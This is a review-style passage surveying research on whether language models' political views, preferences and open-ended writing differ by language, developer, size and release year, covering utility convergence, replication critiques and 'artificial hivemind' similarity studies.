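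These tests compare average positions, but open models could have the same average as closed ones and still differ more from one another. Many studies of open-weight models use small ones, partly because researchers can run them on a single graphics processor, so it is easy to mistake an effect of size for an effect of openness.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) compared different sizes of open-weight models from the same family. They gave seven models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction in each. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored in several quadrants depending on the language, while nearly all the results for the 32B version clustered tightly in the libertarian left. Larger versions of Llama and Qwen also scored closer to the libertarian left than smaller ones.

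Some of the small models' scatter comes from unreliable answers. Llama 3.1 8B almost always gave a usable answer in English, but at least 29% of its answers in Russian were unusable. Small models also showed fewer reliable differences between languages. Qwen3 8B's economic scores differed significantly in 13 of the 91 pairings of the 14 languages, compared with 33 for Qwen3 32B. The larger models' results were generally closer together, but their answers probably varied less with the wording, which makes small differences easier to detect.

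This fits the earlier finding that Gemma 3 1B looked centrist because it answered economic questions more or less at random. But some small models do hold consistent positions on some subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B still favored China, and Mistral 7B still disfavored it, under three other wordings of Bladon and Bent's question. The evidence suggests that open-weight models have a wider spread of positions mainly because many of them are small, though a few differences on particular subjects are real.

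Open weights can also widen the range because anyone can alter the model. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted models' political answers in several languages by adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained Bielik on 1,180 survey answers in under 15 minutes. This brought it 16.8% closer to the five American groups it had matched worst, but afterwards its worst matches were older Chinese people. The default answers of open-weight models therefore understate the variety users could produce, although changing a model to suit one group can make it a worse match for another.

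### Does language matter more than the company?

In Han and Liu's survey test, answers clustered more by language than by model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of language and model across 11 models from nine developers in five countries, using 16 languages and 14 topics. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The team converted the texts to embeddings and trained a simple classifier to separate the texts for the position from those against it. The neutral point is where the neutral texts fall between these two sides.

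Differences between texts within a combination accounted for 88% of all the variation, mostly because their prompts were worded differently. The researchers attributed 62% of the remaining 12% to language, 26% to topic and 12% to the model, so language accounted for about 7.4% of all the variation and the model for about 1.4%. Few languages shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic, so these results don't justify calling one language more conservative than another.

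One weakness of this result as evidence about values is that each model's own arguments set the scale. A model that wrote timid arguments for democracy could get the same score as one that wrote bold arguments, if each model's neutral texts fell halfway between its own extremes. The method could therefore miss large political differences between companies.

Second, all the models received the same translated phrases, so any oddity in a translation counts as an effect of language. Changing one word for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation may explain part of the language effect, although the researchers think only an unusually large difference in wording could explain all of it.

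Other studies also find a language effect, but their estimates of its relative size differ. On the WVS items, Haslett and colleagues found that matching the language to a person's country raised a model's similarity to that person by 0.042, while matching the developer's country raised it by only 0.008. Neither increase was nearly large enough to close the gap between Chinese people and Americans.

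In the data from Liu and colleagues, language and choice of model have about equal effects on how well a model matches a public. Switching from English to Chinese changed a model's match with the Chinese public by an average of 0.024, and two models answering in English differed by an average of 0.021. For Germany, language made less difference than the model (0.021 against 0.030). These figures compare how well models match a public, so they don't show how well the models match each other.

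The language of a prompt often shifts rival models' answers in the same direction. In March 2026, the LessWrong post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* described a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The models rated how important and positive various things are for society on a scale from 0 to 100. When prompted in Arabic, they generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less.

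For the two larger models, scores on a topic had an average standard deviation of 6 to 7 points across languages. The author tested few languages and didn't report how far apart the models were within each one, so we can't tell whether language or developer matters more. But the shared shift suggests that someone who asks only in Arabic won't necessarily get more varied answers by switching to another company's model. Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar pattern among eleven models. Each model's scores across languages and topics correlated with the average of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

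In Barmettler's study, models voted yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums, which allows a more direct comparison. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, though it may have memorized some of the results, which would help keep its votes consistent. In German, it agreed with the public's decision on 47 referendums and Grok agreed on 29, so they must have voted differently on at least 18, or 38%. For GPT-5.4 users, switching companies could therefore matter far more than switching languages. Mistral's model was consistent across the four languages only 50% of the time, so its users could get a different recommendation just by switching languages.

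## Are models becoming more alike with each release?

Most studies of models' values test each model once, so they can't show whether rival companies' models are converging. A few compare weaker models with stronger ones, or older models with newer ones. Nearly all the longer time series are about how models write, which is easier to track than what they value.

### Turning choices into scores

The best-known evidence on values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose method the AI Values Dashboard adapted. The researchers drew up 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two events at a time and made it choose the one it preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

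The scoring resembles the Bradley–Terry method, except that each event x gets a variance σₓ² as well as a utility score μₓ. A model's choices can therefore be less consistent for some events than for others. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x scores 1 point more than y and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. With variances of 0.25, it should choose x 92% of the time.

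Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives a list of 500 scores, and the researchers compared different models' lists by cosine similarity. According to the main text, they used 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more similar lists. The researchers call this "utility convergence". They chart the rise in similarity and describe it as substantial, but don't give a figure for it. In a separate test with 150 US policy proposals, most of the models also formed a tight group.

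The trend is measured against capability rather than release date, and it provides little evidence about frontier models from rival companies. Of the 33 models listed in an appendix, 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and nine are versions of Meta's Llama. The five proprietary models come from only three companies.

Less random choices could also produce the trend without any change in values. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often a model chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples. The rate fell sharply with model size, to below 1% for the largest models. If r is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same model's scores, then for two models

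observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.8. If the reliability (r) of each model's measured preferences is 0.3, their measured correlation will be 0.24. If r is 0.9 for both, it will be 0.72, which is three times as high even though the true correlation hasn't changed.

Better reading comprehension could have a similar effect, because any model that understands the descriptions should prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. Most people would too, but the study had no human sample, so it can't show whether capable models are more alike than people. The closest it came was using Llama 3.3 70B to imitate politicians. The correlation was positive even between the imitations of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, at 0.13, and it was 0.98 between those of Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

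Studies that compare models with people don't show how close the models are to each other. Larger models come closer to the human average on self-driving-car dilemmas, while more capable ones move away from it on moral foundations.

### Does the result hold up?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. This is a good reason to doubt that the preferences are strong, since a forced choice can make a slight preference look firm. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models are converging, because two models can share the same slight preferences.

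Khan and colleagues also tested five models from five companies on 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved the results by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability in GPT-4o, whose utility scores stayed similar across seven languages and several ways of phrasing the question. Both results can be right. Very different events, such as one involving a kayak and one involving an asteroid, keep their order even if their scores move a little, while a small shift can change an answer on a four-point scale.

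*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) repeated the scoring with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, which confirms that the models' choices fit consistent rankings. The study didn't compare the models with each other, so it doesn't show whether their rankings are converging.

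### Which sentences matter

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) covers a different kind of judgement, with both a human baseline and models from several years. In the study, 18 models from 11 companies ranked the sentences in each of 120 web documents by importance. People had highlighted these documents for their own purposes.

In a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 of their top 14 sentences in common, while two readers had 4.1 in common. Much of this overlap comes from the position and length of the sentences, so the researchers calculated

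excess agreement = (shared − expected) / chosen

where "expected" is the overlap that position and length would produce. It was 5.9 sentences for the two models and 3.5 for the readers, which gives an excess of 0.20 for the models and 0.04 for the readers.

| Who is compared | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 |
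| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |

Agreement between models roughly tripled in two years, from 0.056 to 0.178. The consistency of OpenAI's models nearly tripled too, from 0.101 for GPT-4o to 0.272 for GPT-5.4. If those two models are typical of their generations, the rise in consistency alone would have raised agreement between models to about 0.15 (0.056 × 0.272/0.101). This rough estimate suggests that newer models agree more mainly because their choices are less random. Whatever the reason, someone who asks each model once is now more likely to see a second model pick the same sentences as the first.

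The trend by year may also reflect differences in the types of model tested. The five models from 2024 included four open-weight models and no frontier models, while the six from 2026 included one open-weight model and three frontier models. When the researchers added four newer OpenAI models, released within a few months of each other, they found no steady rise.

The comparison with readers is not quite fair either, because only the models had instructions, and the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they also selected sentences at random from the models' lists, the gap between models and readers halved but did not disappear.

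### The "artificial hivemind"

Most research on similar writing starts from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They describe 25 of these models in detail. On average, the embeddings of answers from two different models had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, which doesn't mean that the answers shared 71% to 82% of their text.

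Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. That is about the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues reported, which makes their scores less striking. Jiang and colleagues note that their comparison with unrelated answers is only a guide to the scale.

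The critics also dispute the claim that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. In the 750 answers they collected, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. In a set of answers from Jiang's team, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The claim was therefore inaccurate, but the answers were, if anything, more alike than if they had split evenly between the two metaphors.

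Neither study included answers from people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) used 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. For each request, it compared about three human answers with 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
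| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Models were more alike than people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all included one of two tiny models that often wrote nonsense outside English.

This is the best evidence that models' open-ended answers are less varied than people's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Shortening them made little difference when the researchers compared repeated answers from one model, but they didn't try this when comparing different models. They also used only one embedding program for the comparison between models. Another program gave the people's answers a similarity of 0.727 instead of 0.657. Because the study covers one set of models, it can't show whether the gap is growing.

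### Two trends that seem to conflict

The longest time series suggests that models are converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, collected answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used Jiang's 100 requests and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses for ten everyday objects. They divided the releases into nine successive periods and compared models from different providers within each period.

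On the creativity test, the average distance between two providers' answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The team repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a different selection of models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time, so a few unusual models are unlikely to have caused the result. The larger drop might not appear with objects other than the ten in the test.

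In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied five open-weight families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), taking one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They used 25 measures to compare at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed repeated answers from the same model becoming more alike, and 14 of 21 showed answers from different models becoming less alike.

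| What the measure compares | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | −10.0% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (two measures) | +1.2% and +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing lines | +169.0% |

Patel and colleagues compared models only by embeddings of whole answers, and by that measure Qiu's models converged too. The disagreement between the studies comes from Qiu's other measures.

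Whole-answer embeddings mostly reflect the general subject, so two answers can become closer overall while their details diverge. Differences in length may contribute. If one model makes ten points and another makes the same ten plus twenty more, the answers will have much the same subject, but most of the longer answer will have no counterpart in the shorter one. The growing difference in length fits this explanation, although Qiu and colleagues didn't test it.

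The embedding trend itself has two possible causes. For embeddings of standard length, the average distance between the answers of models A and B is

D_between = (D_A + D_B)/2 + ½‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

D_A and D_B are the average distances between two answers from the same model, and μ_A and μ_B are the models' average embeddings. The distance between models can therefore fall because their typical answers become more alike or because each model becomes more repetitive.

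In the multilingual study, the average distance was 0.250 between answers from different models and 0.143 between two answers from the same model, so more than half of the distance between models was variation that also appears when someone asks one model twice. If that variation fell from 0.143 to 0.100, the distance between models would drop by 17% even if their typical answers didn't change.

Patel's team collected only one answer per model to each request, so they can't separate these causes. Some or all of the decline could come from each model repeating itself more. That can't explain Qiu's opposite result, where answers from the same model became more alike but answers from different models became less alike. The models' typical answers must therefore have moved apart. For example, the distance in how common their words were fell from 0.097 to 0.080 for answers from the same model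 and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 for answers from different models.

Qiu's sentence-by-sentence result probably deserves more weight than the embedding result on the content of answers, because its method better matched people's judgments of meaning. But it comes from only five models a year, all open-weight, and their sizes varied. The count of 14 measures out of 21 is also a poor summary, because many of the measures concern form rather than content and some overlap, such as those for opening and closing lines.

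Training may make the content of models' writing more alike even when style varies. Qiu and colleagues followed models from two published post-training recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, the embedding distance between them was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after training on preferred answers and to 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Sentence-level content and wording also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping pre-training data caused the convergence they saw in preferences, but later training seems to contribute to convergence too, at least in writing.

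### From similar writing to similar values

Two models can both call time a river and still disagree about abortion, or take the same position on abortion in essays that share hardly a phrase. Jiang's team drew its 100 requests from a set of real ones, 58% of which asked for creative content, and an answer about iPhone cases reveals little about a model's moral or political positions.

Embeddings can mislead even on a political question. An essay for legal abortion and one against it may get a high similarity score because both discuss subjects such as pregnancy, medicine and the law. Two essays on the same side may score lower if one is about privacy and the other about poverty. Rising similarity scores could therefore mean that models increasingly discuss the same aspects of a question, whether or not they reach the same conclusion.

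Similar writing is better evidence about the range of ideas that users see. If every company's model suggests the same few uses for a brick, asking a second model adds little. Likewise, if every model gave the same reasons in answering a moral question, users would miss other reasons even if the models' verdicts differed. To detect this, a study would have to identify the reasons and verdicts in the answers, which a single similarity score doesn't do.

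Zhou and Ackerman give another reason not to treat a model's preferences and its writing as measures of the same thing. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if their text won a competition. AI judges who weren't told the rankings preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The study measured quality rather than opinions, but it shows that a consistent preference in one setting can have no detectable effect in another.

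Political tests allow a rough comparison of models' opinions over time. The models Rozado tested, from 2023 and early 2024, had the same average score on the economic axis of the Political Compass as the newer ones Sakhawat and colleagues tested. The standard deviation fell only from 1.7 to 1.4. With so few models in each group, that drop could easily be due to chance, and the two studies used different methods and a different mix of companies.

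Results for a single company, OpenAI, also suggest little movement. In their study of 106 models and ten basic values, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.08 from the human average and the much later GPT-5 was 0.97 away. Both scored highest on stimulation. To compare companies in the same way, researchers would need to ask several generations of each company's models the same value questions repeatedly, and also survey a sample of people.
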